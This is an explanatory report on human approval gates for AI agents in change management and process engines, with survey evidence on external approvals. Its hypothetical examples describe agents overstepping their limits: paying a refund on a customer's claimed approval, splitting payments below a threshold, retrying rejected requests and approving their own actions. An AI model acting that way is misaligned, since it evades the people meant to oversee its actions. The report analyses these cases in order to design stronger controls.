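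- **Risk statement:** Low. The standby server will carry the work during the upgrade, and the team can reverse the upgrade in ten minutes.
- **Back-out plan:** Restore the disk from the snapshot.

This would work well for a server that stores no data, and the agent may have based it on past upgrades of such servers. But the warehouse application keeps new orders on its own disk. If the upgrade caused trouble an hour after users had moved back, restoring the snapshot would erase that hour's orders.

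The engineer reads the drafts, finds nothing wrong and accepts them. The agent saves them to the change request, which is still in her name. She fills in the risk questionnaire and, relying on the back-out plan, answers yes to the question about whether the team can easily reverse the change. The questionnaire produces a low rating. The calculator has no rule about servers that store orders, so it also produces a low rating, and the higher of the two is still low.

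When the change moves to Assess, ServiceNow creates the approval records for her team. Her manager sees a clear plan, a low risk rating and a quick way to undo the change. He may not open the full request, since ServiceNow's *Platform Approval assistance AI agent* (2025) describes another agent that lists pending approvals in a chat and lets people approve or reject them there. The plan, the rating and the back-out steps all depend on the first agent's mistaken assumption that the server stores no data, though they look like separate reasons to approve. Because the risk is low, the manager's approval is also the final authorisation, so the CAB never receives the request and nobody from the warehouse gets a chance to mention the orders.

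An engineer writing the plan herself could have made the same mistake, but she might have looked at the server's disk to write the back-out steps. With the agent's draft, she didn't need to. gregmorriso expects AI-written drafts to improve change records and so make risk ratings more accurate. That seems plausible where engineers would otherwise leave the fields nearly empty, but in this case the complete, well-written plan led the engineer to give the wrong answer about risk.

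The company could reduce this problem by rating risk from facts that neither the agent nor the engineer supplies. For example, its inventory could mark every server that stores live data, and a calculator rule could rate upgrades to those servers as high-risk. ServiceNow uses the higher of the rule's rating and the one based on the engineer's answers, so the request would go to the CAB regardless of those answers. The board would still read the agent's plan, so the company should also require a trial of the back-out steps on a copy of the server. If the team placed a few orders after the upgrade in that trial, it would find them missing once it restored the snapshot.

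## How does a business-process engine wait for a person, and how do agents use that wait?

A business-process engine waits for a person by saving the state of the process and stopping. It resumes when somebody completes a task, perhaps months later, and an AI agent taking part in the process doesn't need to run in the meantime. How much protection this gives depends on where the process places the wait. The agent can't pay without a person if every route to a payment goes through that person's task, but it may do so if asking a person is just one of the tools it can choose.

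### From a diagram to a waiting task

Companies usually draw processes for an engine in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body. OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014) describes a flowchart-like notation that business staff can use themselves, yet precise enough to translate into software. ISO/IEC (2013) published a slightly earlier version unchanged as standard 19510.

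Suppose a shop draws its refund process in BPMN. One task looks up the order, and a person makes the decision in a user task called "Approve refund". A gateway, drawn as a diamond, then leads either to a branch that pays the refund or to one that sends the customer a refusal.

The engine starts a new run of the process for each customer's request and tracks how far the run has got with a marker called a token. When the token reaches "Approve refund", the engine creates a task and the run stops there, according to *User tasks* in the documentation for Camunda, a commercial process engine. By then the engine has stored the order number, the amount and the token's position, so restarting the server loses nothing. Somebody claims the task from a list, opens a form, chooses to approve or reject the refund, and completes the task. The engine copies the form's answers into the run's data and moves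 the token to the gateway, where the decision determines which branch the run follows.

The engine may do a lot of work as soon as someone completes a task. A user of Camunda 7, an older version, asked in the forum thread *Task doesn't disappear after completion* why a finished task stayed on screen while a ten-second script ran. The reply explained that the engine continues to the next point where it has to wait, all in one transaction. Clicking the task again eventually produced an error. An approver who saw that error might well think the approval had failed when, for example, the approved payment was already going through.

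Camunda lets a designer list candidate users and groups for a task, but in current releases of its task list, separate authorisation rules control who sees or receives the task. Naming the finance managers as candidates therefore doesn't, by itself, restrict the task to them.

### The life cycle of a human task

OASIS, another standards body, published WS-HumanTask, a specification that defines the states a person's task can be in. OASIS's *Web Services* (2010) calls the people who may take a task its potential owners and the person who takes it the actual owner.

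| State | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The task exists but isn't yet available to anyone | The engine or an administrator assigns potential owners |
| Ready | Several people could take it | One of them claims it |
| Reserved | It has an actual owner, who hasn't started | The owner starts work |
| InProgress | The owner is working on it | The owner completes it or releases it to the others |
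| Completed | The owner finished the work | None |
| Failed | The work ended in an error | None |

A task with only one potential owner skips Ready and goes to Reserved. IBM (2025) still describes the same states for its users, although the specification is old.

A task marked "completed" may have ended in approval or rejection. In the specification's example, a bank sends large mortgages to an approver, who completes the task by approving or rejecting the loan. The task's output records the decision, so anyone calculating an approval rate has to read the outputs instead of counting completed tasks.

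The specification also requires the engine to create the task even if the search for potential owners fails or finds nobody. An administrator then has to nominate an approver, so a misspelt group name would delay a refund but not let it through. Designers can add timers that remind people about an unanswered task, reassign it or stop the agent.

WS-HumanTask treats notifications separately. A notification appears in people's task lists, but the process that sent it continues without waiting. The card that Bertram's first team posted in a chat channel was a notification.

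Under the standard, each task also has a history of who claimed, delegated or completed it and when. An auditor could use this to find approvals that somebody completed three seconds after opening them, which is probably too short to check a refund properly. A long gap proves little, because the approver may have been doing something else.

### Two different people

Segregation of duties often takes the form of the four-eyes principle, which requires two different people to act. An engine can readily enforce it because it already has a record of who did each earlier step. *BPEL4People Revisited* describes how a process can use that record to give the next task to somebody else. Progress' *Excluding performers for worksteps* documents the same idea in a commercial engine, where the person who performed one step can't perform another.

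In WS-HumanTask, a task can have "excluded owners", who can't claim or start it even if they belong to a group that could. A companion specification, OASIS's *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People) Specification Version 1.1* (2010), notes that segregation of duties has no element of its own, so designers have to build it from other elements. They can easily get this wrong. For example, Camunda's documentation shows an expression that removes a book's author from its list of reviewers. If a designer uses it only for the candidate list, the author may still be able to open the task.

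As in ServiceNow, the rule also has to cover the person who started the agent. The process should store that person's name at the start and make them an excluded owner of the approval task.

### Waiting without running the model

A language model stores nothing between calls. Each time it chooses a next step, the software around it sends the instructions, the conversation and the results so far. An engine can therefore save all this as ordinary data while it waits for a person, then send it to the model once the answer arrives. A refund can wait from Friday evening to Tuesday morning without using any model time.

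Without saved state, a program would have to stay running all weekend with the conversation in memory. If the server restarted on Sunday, the program would lose its place and might start the case again, repeating steps such as emailing the customer.

Developers can get the same kind of wait without BPMN. AWS Step Functions, Amazon's workflow service, gives an outside system a task token, a long code unrelated to BPMN's tokens. The workflow pauses until a program returns the code with a result. The code identifies the paused step but not the person deciding. If a company puts the code in an emailed link, the page behind the link has to check who is clicking, or anyone with a forwarded copy could approve.

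Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a built-in function, waitForApproval, which can pause a workflow for months without keeping the agent running. For the list of pending requests, the audit log and a rule requiring several approvers, the guide gives sample code, which needs work before a company could rely on it. The sample's Approve button sends the fixed name "admin", so if a developer copied it unchanged, every approval would be recorded under that name. The code for several approvers stops one person from approving twice, but doesn't stop requesters from approving their own requests.

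BPMN engines tend to include more of this, so a company that already runs refunds through one has less to build. A company that needs a single approval step in a new application may find a simple wait function easier to maintain.

The facts can also change during a long wait. By Tuesday, the customer may have got the money back through her bank. *Key Principles in Designing Agents for Production* (Deehan, 2026) is a series that explains how Camunda built its agents on its existing engine. A later part suggests using BPMN events to update an agent that has old information or to cancel work that is no longer relevant. For the refund, a message from the bank could cancel the approval task. That works only if the designer anticipated the bank's message, so the process should also check just before paying that nobody has already refunded the order.

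### An agent inside the diagram

In an ordinary BPMN process, arrows determine which task comes next. BPMN also has the ad-hoc sub-process, a box of tasks that can run in any order, repeat or not run at all. In *Intelligent by Design*, Johnson calls this box the agent's "decision workspace" in Camunda.

Every activity in the box that can start on its own becomes a tool for the model. According to Camunda's *Design and architecture*, the activity's ID becomes the tool's name and its documentation field becomes the tool's description. When the model calls a tool, the engine runs the activity and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and then the token leaves the box.

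This partly answers Calvanese and colleagues' worry that an agent may choose an action that isn't in the diagram. The agent chooses the order of its actions, but it can only choose from the activities in the box. How much this limits the agent depends on how narrow those activities are. A "Refund this order" tool is narrow, but a tool that sends any request to the payment system would let the agent do almost anything there, and the diagram would look just as simple.

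Camunda released its first version in early 2025. Deehan reports that it has since worked with more than 130 customers and that this work has led to over 30 working prototypes aimed at production. Those figures suggest companies are interested, but they don't show how many agents handle real cases or how often approvers stop a mistake.

### A refund with a gate and a refund without one

Suppose a customer wants €480 back for a coffee machine that she says arrived broken. An agent can look up the order, read her messages and arrange a refund. The shop wants a person to approve refunds of this size, and its designer could set this up in two ways.

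To make approval compulsory, the designer puts "Approve refund" and "Pay refund" in the box, joined by an arrow, with a gateway between them that lets only approved refunds through. Deehan calls this "tool gatekeeping". It works because a chain of connected tasks counts as one tool, and the agent can start it only from the first task. When the agent calls the tool, the engine creates a task for a person. Nothing the customer writes can make the engine start at "Pay refund" instead.

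The designer puts "Pay refund" and "Ask a person" in the box as separate tools. The agent's instructions are to ask a person about any refund over €100. It usually does, but this customer has written that the store manager already agreed to the refund. The agent takes this as the approval it needs and calls "Pay refund". The engine pays because the diagram doesn't require the agent to ask a person first.

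Only the compulsory gate is an approval gate. The agent asks the optional question only if it recognises that it needs help, and an agent that has misunderstood a case may see no reason to ask. Better instructions will probably make it ask more often, but they can't guarantee that it will ask.

Vendors' examples nonetheless often let the agent decide whether to ask a person. Johnson's message-delivery agent has an "Ask an Expert" task to use when it lacks information such as an email address. Oracle's *Run and Test Human Approval in the AI Agent* gives an expenses agent two tools, "Auto approve Expense Report" and "Request Human Approval", and tests it with a $65 lamp. Camunda's page on user tasks describes them as the tool an agent commonly calls to escalate a decision or request approval. Letting the agent decide when to ask for an address is sensible, since it can usually detect that the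 address is missing. Deciding whether a person should approve an expense is a much harder judgement to leave to the agent.

In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent, and a reviewer spots three-quarters of the fraudulent ones she sees. With a compulsory gate, she sees all 20 and stops 15, a catch rate of 75%. If the agent chooses when to ask her and asks about only 12 of the 20, she stops nine, and the catch rate falls to 45%. She may read less carefully at the compulsory gate, where she has 1,000 requests to read instead of perhaps 100. But the optional question would catch more fraud only if she spotted fewer than 45% of the fraudulent requests at the gate.

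A company can reduce that workload without letting the agent choose which actions a person reviews. Deehan suggests putting an automatic check or a table of rules before the action. For example, a rule could send only refunds over €100 to a person. The rule should apply that limit to the total refunded on an order, because otherwise the agent could pay €480 as five refunds of €96 without a person's approval.

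#### Ways around a compulsory gate

Deehan's pattern puts the approval step inside a single tool, so a designer has to remember to add it to every tool that needs it. If the box also contains "Send gift card" without an approval step, the agent can give the customer €480 without any approval. Camunda's *AI Agent connector* describes an alternative in which the designer draws the agent's whole loop and can put an approval step between the model's choice and any tool. That would also cover tools added later, but Camunda calls it the most complex configuration and recommends a simpler one for most uses.

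A rejected agent may also try again. Suppose it requests the same fraudulent refund three times, and each request goes to a different reviewer with an independent 25% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is about 58%. The process could record the first rejection and refuse further requests for that order, or at least show the next reviewer the earlier decision.

An approval gate can also fail because the agent doesn't wait for the answer. Camunda lets an agent call a process as a tool. If the agent uses a call activity, BPMN's element for running another process, the tool waits for that process to finish and returns its output. If the agent uses an MCP client, a connector for reaching outside tools, the tool returns an identifier as soon as the process starts. An agent that started an approval process this way might take the identifier to mean that someone had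 approved the refund or that it had gone through. The payment should therefore be inside the approval process, after the person's task, so that an agent that misreads the identifier can't trigger it.

The designer could also leave the payment out of the agent's box. The agent would investigate and propose a refund, and the surrounding process would show the proposal to a person and make the payment. UiPath, which sells automation software, recommends that a person review an agent's output in the surrounding process, as well as letting the agent pause to ask for input. Keeping the payment outside the box is the easiest design to check, because the agent has no payment tool. It doesn't suit work where the agent must see the result of one risky action before choosing the next.

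### Carrying out exactly what the person approved

An approval should apply to one particular action. For the refund, that action is returning €480 for order 1182 to the card that paid for it. The process should save those values before the person sees them, then use the saved values both on the form and for the payment.

If the agent plans again after the approval, it can take an action that the person didn't approve. Suppose the approval task returns only the word "approved" to the model, which then writes the payment call. While the request was waiting, the customer sent another email asking for the money to go to a different bank account. The model reads both and fills in the new account number. The log records that a person approved the refund and that the engine paid it, but nobody approved sending €480 to that account.

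The compulsory gate avoids this if the designer sets up the data properly. The agent writes the input values when it calls the tool, and the engine stores them while the person decides. The payment step then reads the stored values without calling the model again. The designer must also prevent other parts of the process from overwriting them during the wait. One safeguard is to save a separate copy for the approval and block the payment step if the two copies differ.

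Cloudflare handles this for agents that write short programs instead of making one tool call at a time. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, Cloudflare's software records the function and its input values, then stops. After approval, it runs the same program again from the start, taking the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them. It then makes the approved call and continues. Because the model doesn't write a new program, it can't change the approved input values, such as an account number. *Agent-First Tool API* gets a similar result by saving the complete call.

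The details shown to the approver also have to match the payment. Cloudflare's sample code for expenses sets the amount on the approver's list to zero, as a placeholder for the developer to replace, while the payment uses the real figure. If the developer forgot to replace the zero, the approver would see "$0" in large type above a message giving the actual amount. An agent's summary can create a less obvious mismatch, for instance by calling €480 "the delivery charge". The form should therefore take the amount and account directly from the values the payment step will use, and show the agent's explanation separately.

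An approval to "refund the full value of order 1182" can come to cover more than the approver expected, like the condition in ServiceNow's record-deleting tool. This could happen if someone later adds a €900 grinder to the order. Storing the amount as "€480" avoids that. If a final check finds that the order has changed, the process should request a new approval instead of letting the agent adjust the amount.

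Sometimes the approver wants to change the proposal, perhaps by refunding €400 and letting the customer keep the accessories. By default, Camunda copies all submitted form data into the process, so an editable field could let the approver change the amount. The payment then has to use the €400, and the log should keep both the agent's amount and the approver's. Otherwise the record will show a plain approval, even though the approver corrected the agent.

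### Flowable's version

Flowable, another maker of process engines, puts its orchestrator agent in a CMMN (Case Management Model and Notation) diagram, which describes which steps are possible and under what conditions instead of setting out a sequence. Flowable's *Orchestrator Agent Deep Dive* argues that this suits work whose path nobody knows in advance, and that BPMN is less flexible because it fixes the order of events. Camunda's ad-hoc sub-process provides much of the same flexibility within BPMN, so the choice of notation matters less than Flowable's argument implies.

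Flowable's engine checks whether to call the agent whenever something in the case changes, such as when a customer uploads a photograph of a broken coffee machine. The agent doesn't run in a continuous loop until it has an answer. The engine prepares the input and calls the model in the background, so a slow model doesn't block the people working on the case or tie up the database. It allows only one agent operation at a time per case so that operations don't interfere with each other. The engine retries background jobs that fail. Repeating a model call is harmless, but a payment needs its own protection against running twice.

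For each step the agent can influence, the designer chooses whether the agent may start it automatically or only suggest it to a person. If "Pay refund" is a suggestion, it waits until someone accepts it. The agent can't change the setting, so this gate is compulsory. But the gate only controls whether the step starts, so the person accepting it also needs to see the amount and the account.

The designer could instead let "Pay refund" start automatically once a condition holds, such as a "refund approved" field being set to yes. A person's task would normally set that field. But according to Flowable, the engine may use the model's reply to update the case's data or complete tasks, depending on how the designer set up the case. If that setup lets the reply set "refund approved", the agent can approve its own refund. An arrow from the person's task to the payment makes the order easy to check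 in Camunda's version, but in Flowable's a reviewer also has to find everything that can change the field.

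## How do agent platforms decide which actions need approval?

Agent platforms mostly leave this decision to their customers, and advise them to sort actions by how much harm each could do and how hard it would be to undo. Harmless actions then run immediately, while dangerous ones wait for a person to approve them. This resembles ITIL's division of changes into standard, normal and emergency. But ITIL pre-authorises tested procedures, whereas platforms often pre-authorise tools, which an agent can use in ways nobody has tried.

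### AWS's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides an agent's actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent carries them out on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk, and the agent carries them out while an operator stays informed. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit approval first. For a database agent, listing slow queries would probably be an autonomous action, turning on connection pooling in a test database might be a notify action, and deleting a table would be an approve action.

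The tiers are meant to save reviewers' attention. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that approvals become rubber stamps if every action goes to a person. The two AWS pages disagree about small changes. The first lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, but the second suggests a baseline in which only read-only actions do and even a low-risk write needs one reviewer.

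AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, checks the rules before each tool runs. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule meant to let only a user called John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of $500 or less. But the published rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This harmless slip is a good reason to test rules at their limits, because the gateway enforces them as written.

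A platform also needs a way to assign each call to a tier. AWS advises against relying on a language model that reads the same material as the agent, because a malicious email that leads the agent to make a payment could also lead the model to rate that payment as low-risk. AWS prefers fixed rules, which can still account for circumstances such as the time of day or a sudden run of similar requests.

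### Microsoft and HiveMQ

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the builder decides which tools need approval. A Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) describes a switch that makes an agent pause before it uses a particular tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. A person can then approve the call, approve it for the session, or deny it.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, has two main modes. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems, but lists Autonomous as the default for incident plans and scheduled tasks. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft had said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without a person's approval. New agents still start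 with read-only access, so the default matters only once a company grants more access, and the company should check the mode at that point.

HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial equipment, sorts actions into three "lanes". In the middle lane, Supervised, the agent asks a person but by default goes ahead if nobody answers within five minutes, according to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*. That is closer to AWS's notify tier than to an approval gate. The lane can also depend on the agent's confidence, so that the agent acts alone only when it is, say, at least 95% confident. This is a weak safeguard, since an agent that has misread a sensor may still be very confident.

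HiveMQ is more helpful on what "reversible" means. It suggests asking how long it would take to restore the previous state, and whether anybody outside the system will act on the result before then. By that test, an email to a customer is irreversible, and HiveMQ puts it in the strictest lane. In the Azure agent's Review mode, however, the Approve and Deny buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email without approval unless the company adds another control.

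### ITIL's classes beside the agents' tiers

The table below compares these tiers with ITIL's three classes. Break-glass access is the emergency use of permissions that a person or program doesn't normally have.

| ITIL class | Nearest arrangement for agents | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard change | Pre-authorised action (autonomous or notify) | Nobody approves each instance | ITIL assesses a procedure with fixed steps, but a tool can take new inputs and run in a new order |
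| Normal change | Individually approved action | A person decides on this case | A board considers a whole change days ahead, but an agent's approver may see one call just before it runs |
| Emergency change | Break-glass access | Urgency justifies a shorter route | An emergency change is a decision about one change, but break-glass access may allow many |

The emergency row is the weakest match. In AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, "break-glass" means people doing the work by hand after the agents have failed. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes a closer match. If the Azure agent lacks permission for a command, an administrator can let it run the command with the administrator's own permissions, and the result shows who agreed.

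An emergency change normally gets a review afterwards as well. The US Internal Revenue Service's *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026), based on ITIL 4, forbids staff to close an emergency change before that review. It also requires any record to be closed automatically after 60 days awaiting review, so the two rules conflict if nobody reviews the change in that time. A log of who lent an agent their permissions is useful for such a review but doesn't replace it.

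Some products have borrowed ITIL's classes. ServiceNow's *Standard change template recommender AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that asks whether the user wants a standard, normal or emergency change. According to Salesforce's *Discover the Change Request Management Lifecycle*, Agentforce can create change requests, which staff can classify in the same three ways. Elementum's *The Enterprise Guide to Agentic AI for ITSM* proposes that low-risk standard changes run autonomously while other changes go to human approvers. These products are all for managing IT services, where staff already use ITIL's terms.

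The approval tiers on general agent platforms resemble ITIL's, but the evidence doesn't show that they came from ITIL. AWS explains its tiers by impact and reversibility, without mentioning ITIL. Microsoft writes of "pre-approved sub-agents" for repeatable tasks, which sounds like ITIL's standard change. Anyone with too many requests and too few reviewers might well come up with tiers independently. A platform with ITIL-like tiers therefore may not have ITIL's safeguards, such as the assessment that comes before a change gets standard status.

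### Why a pre-approved tool is not a standard change

Atlassian explains that a standard change needs no new assessment because its process has already been assessed, so each run has to be like the assessed one. But two calls to a "send email" tool may share only the tool, since the recipient, text and attachment can all be new.

The order of calls matters too. If an agent may read customer records and may send emails, it can email the records to a stranger using only pre-approved actions. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how AWS checks each call against what the agent has already done in the session. A rule can require one tool to run before another. It can also require an input to match an earlier tool's output exactly, so that a payment could go only to the account number that the customer database returned. Companies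 can first run these rules in a log-only mode, which records the results without enforcing them.

A list of permitted sequences is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which covers only the sequences somebody thought of. It also brings the agent's work much closer to a standard change. But it removes most of the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, which may be why the company wanted an agent.

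A fixed procedure can still cause harm if someone enters a wrong input. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how an authorised employee, following an established playbook, tried to remove a few servers from Amazon's storage service. The employee entered one input incorrectly and removed many more than intended, and the service took over four hours to return to normal in the affected region. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of the service below its minimum capacity.

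### Restarting one server and restarting all of them

A shop's website might run on 40 servers and need 30 at its busiest. Restarting one server often clears a memory fault, and the other 39 carry the load in the meantime, but restarting all 40 at once takes the website down. Both actions use the same "restart" tool, so a list that marks the tool as low-risk permits both.

HiveMQ describes the same problem with sensors. Changing a threshold on one sensor has the same risk tier as changing it across a whole site, so HiveMQ advises choosing the approval lane by the widest effect the action could have. Under that rule, the shop would have to wake somebody at 3 a.m. to approve a single restart. It could instead pre-authorise only some of the actions the tool can perform.

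The shop could start by restricting the tool's parameters to a single server ID. AWS's ready-made restart procedure can instead find its targets by tag, according to *Run automated operations at scale*. This is convenient, but the number of servers restarted then depends on how many carry the tag when the procedure runs.

The permission should also cover only the 40 web servers, so that the agent can't restart the payment database. On Azure, a company can limit an agent's permissions to one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. This controls which servers the agent can reach but not how many it restarts in an hour.

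A limit of one server per call doesn't help if the agent makes 40 calls in a minute. The shop therefore needs to limit restarts across calls, perhaps to two servers at a time and ten in an hour. Something outside the agent has to count the restarts, because 40 separate sessions could each restart one server. AWS's automation service can cap how many servers run a procedure at once. AWS's *Control automations at scale* explains that the service starts with one server and waits for the result before sending the procedure to two more. The cap applies separately in each account and region, so with servers in three regions, a limit of two allows six simultaneous restarts.

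Even a slow restart rate can do a lot of damage if the servers don't come back. At two restarts every five minutes, without the hourly limit, the shop would fall below 30 working servers within half an hour. The tool should stop when a restarted server fails to return, and refuse any restart that would leave fewer than 30 working. AWS added a similar minimum in 2017.

In conference slides, Google engineers Schulman and Perot (2018) list "overmatching / inadequate limiting" among the common patterns in these failures. They recommend one central service that checks safety limits for different kinds of automation. For the shop, that service would count restarts by both the agent and the software-release tool, which has no record of the agent's restarts.

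With these limits in place, the pre-authorised restart is close to a standard change. An eleventh restart within the hour would go to a person for approval, who might investigate why the first ten hadn't fixed the problem.

### Limits on standing permission

A reviewer who has approved the same restart many times will probably want to approve it permanently. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant and accepts it for routine operations if the grant covers a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation, and the company should be able to audit and revoke every grant. AWS says companies should not issue wildcard grants, which approve all future operations of some type whatever their inputs, because these effectively remove human oversight of that type.

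A standing grant also changes what the reviewer has to think about. She can judge a single restart by looking at that server, but before approving all future restarts she has to imagine the worst one the grant would allow, even though the screen still shows her an ordinary one.

Copilot Studio's "approve for the session" option is a standing approval that lasts until the session ends. If it covers every later call to the same tool, a person who approves a €20 payment for the session has also approved a later €2,000 payment. Session approval is therefore safer for tools that limit the payment amount.

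### How a tier list drifts

Companies usually add exceptions for good reasons, such as reducing the load on an advisory board, which Red Hat says is often understaffed and meets too rarely. Agents create the same pressure to add exceptions. Microsoft suggests watching the Azure agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switching the patterns "you consistently approve" to Autonomous. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but if a reviewer approves everything without reading it, every action would qualify. New exceptions may also become easier to add, since ServiceNow's *Agentic AI in change management* lists an agent skill that proposes new standard-change templates.

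Another approach is to promote the agent instead of the action. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a new agent can only read, and a score based on its last 50 actions determines when it gets more access. Promotion is slow, but the agent is demoted immediately if its safety score drops too far. Fifty actions, like Mojaloop's three successful changes, are too few to rule out occasional harm. Rejections by operators lower the safety score, so an inattentive operator makes the agent look safer. At the top tier, the agent has full access and its actions are only audited afterwards, which seems to conflict with AWS's separate advice that irreversible actions need approval.

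An entry in the tier list can become unsafe without anybody editing it. Google describes how its automation for setting up groups of servers decayed as more than a thousand changes a day altered the systems around it. The drop in quality took a while to slow the work down. At the shop, developers might start keeping customers' baskets in the web servers' memory. Each restart would then empty some baskets, but the tier list would still mark restarts as low-risk. New integrations can have a similar effect. Architecture & Governance's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* uses the term "authority drift" for cases such as an agent that could only read and summarise until a new integration let it notify outside partners, which nobody had approved.

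One remedy is to treat each addition to the list as a change in its own right. AWS classes an increase in an agent's autonomy as high-risk and asks for automated tests, then approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. This should slow the list's growth, but it won't remove entries that have become unsafe. AWS's *Appendix A* also recommends regular audits of permissions, though it rates the risk of skipping them as medium and the risk of having no tiers as high.

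An audit of the pre-approved actions should start from the log of what the agent did, because someone who reads only the list will probably find that every entry still looks sensible. For server restarts, the auditor should check the log for three things: the most servers the agent restarted in an hour, any inputs it hadn't used before, and any incident that followed soon after a restart. Giving each entry an owner and an expiry date would make it lapse unless somebody renewed it, and a change to the tool or the servers behind it should suspend the entry until somebody retests it. The auditor also needs to read the entries together. One team may have added "read customer records" and another "send email" without any reason to look at each other's entries, and together these would let the agent email customer records.

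## Do external approvals make software changes fail less often?

Researchers who survey software teams have found that teams release more slowly when changes need external approval, meaning approval by someone outside the team. They have found no good evidence that these teams have fewer failed changes. The finding about speed is fairly secure, but the one about failures is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had only a crude measure of failure and couldn't tell whether teams had adopted external approval in response to earlier failures.

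### The 2014 survey

DevOps is a movement to get the people who write software and the people who run it to work closely together and release changes often. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* presents a December 2013 survey of more than 9,200 technical staff in 110 countries. Puppet Labs sold automation software, and the report's co-authors included Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who had both written books promoting DevOps methods, and the academic Nicole Forsgren.

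The report measured a team's performance in three ways: how often it released software, how long a change took to reach live use, and how quickly the team restored service after a failure. Teams that needed external approval did worse on the combined measure, while teams that relied on peer review, in which a colleague on the same team checks the change, did better. External approval had a large negative effect on speed, no effect on restore time and "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". In Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014), a co-author of the report similarly wrote that external approval did "almost nothing to improve stability". Both phrases allow for a small improvement, but the report gives no figure for its size.

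The authors originally used a fourth measure, the change fail rate, but dropped it because it didn't correlate significantly with the other three. It also didn't correlate strongly with any particular practice, including automated testing and monitoring of live systems.

This makes the result for external approval hard to interpret. Most engineers would say that automated tests catch errors, yet teams that tested more did not report clearly lower fail rates. Either the tests did very little for reliability, or people's answers were too imprecise to show their effect. In the second case, the answers were probably also too imprecise to show an effect of approval boards. They did carry some information, though, since high-performing teams reported fail rates half those of the other teams.

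### Four kinds of approval compared

Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, drew on four years of these surveys, with over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, they compared four arrangements:

- someone outside the team approves every change to the live system
- only high-risk changes need approval
- the team relies on peer review
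- there is no approval process

Teams that used peer review or had no approval process had better delivery performance than teams that needed external approval for every change. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate significantly with delivery performance. This last result may matter more to a company that already sorts its changes by risk, because it suggests that a board that reviews only high-risk changes need not slow its teams down.

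Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book's main passage on external approval. External approval was associated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower restoration of service, and had "no correlation with change fail rate". The book concludes that it is worse than having no approval process at all. The results support that conclusion for speed, but they show no difference in how often changes fail, which is a much milder finding than the article's title implies.

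The book also links external approval to longer restore times, whereas the 2014 report found no effect. A link is plausible because waiting for an outside signature delays a repair, though many companies have a faster procedure for emergencies. The later surveys may have shown a stronger link, or the researchers may have analysed the answers differently. The book isn't an independent check on the 2014 report, because its data include that year's survey, according to Octopus Deploy.

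*A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles* (Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 7,522 DevOps professionals. Its abstract lists only restore time as a measure of stability, not change fail rate. A team could therefore score well for stability even if a large share of its changes failed, provided it repaired them quickly.

### The 2019 survey

By 2019 Forsgren was leading DORA, which surveyed almost 1,000 people for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. DORA asked whether significant changes needed "heavyweight" approval, meaning approval by a change advisory board (CAB), a senior manager or someone else outside the team. It also asked whether people clearly understood how to get a change approved.

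Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and those with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in DORA's top group, elite performers. A company can have both heavyweight approval and a clear process, for example a strict board whose requirements everybody understands. DORA recommends explaining the existing process better even where a company can't yet replace it.

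Teams with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, but most of them were still not in that group. Only 12% of all respondents were low performers, so even if very few respondents had heavyweight approval, the share of low performers among teams with it was at most about 31%.

Part of the link also follows from how DORA defined performance. Lead time runs from when a developer commits code to when it works in the live system, so a week waiting for a board adds a week to it. A slow approval process would push a team towards the bottom group even if it had no effect on the quality of changes. The same problem affects the 1.8 figure, because DORA's description of a "clear" process includes being confident of getting approval in good time.

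DORA also tested directly whether formal approval was associated with lower change fail rates, and found no evidence that it was. It didn't publish the estimate, so fail rates could have been about the same with formal approval as without it, or higher.

| Source | Responses | Speed | Restore time | Failed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet Labs | Over 9,200 | Much worse | No effect | Negligible reduction |
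| Forsgren and colleagues | Over 23,000 in four years | Worse | Worse | No correlation |
| DORA | Almost 1,000 | Worse overall performance | Included in overall performance | No evidence of a reduction |

DORA's respondents gave their change fail rate by choosing one of six ranges, the lowest of which was 0–15%. The typical elite, high and medium performers all chose that range, and the typical low performer chose 46–60%. If an approval board halved a team's fail rate from 14% to 7%, the team would still give the same answer. In a large sample, a big effect should still be visible because some teams would move from one range to another, but a modest effect could easily be missed.

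### "Negatively correlated with change failure rates"

DORA's 2019 report has caused confusion with a sentence stating that its earlier research found heavyweight approvals to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that teams with heavier approvals tended to have lower failure rates, the opposite of what DORA argues.

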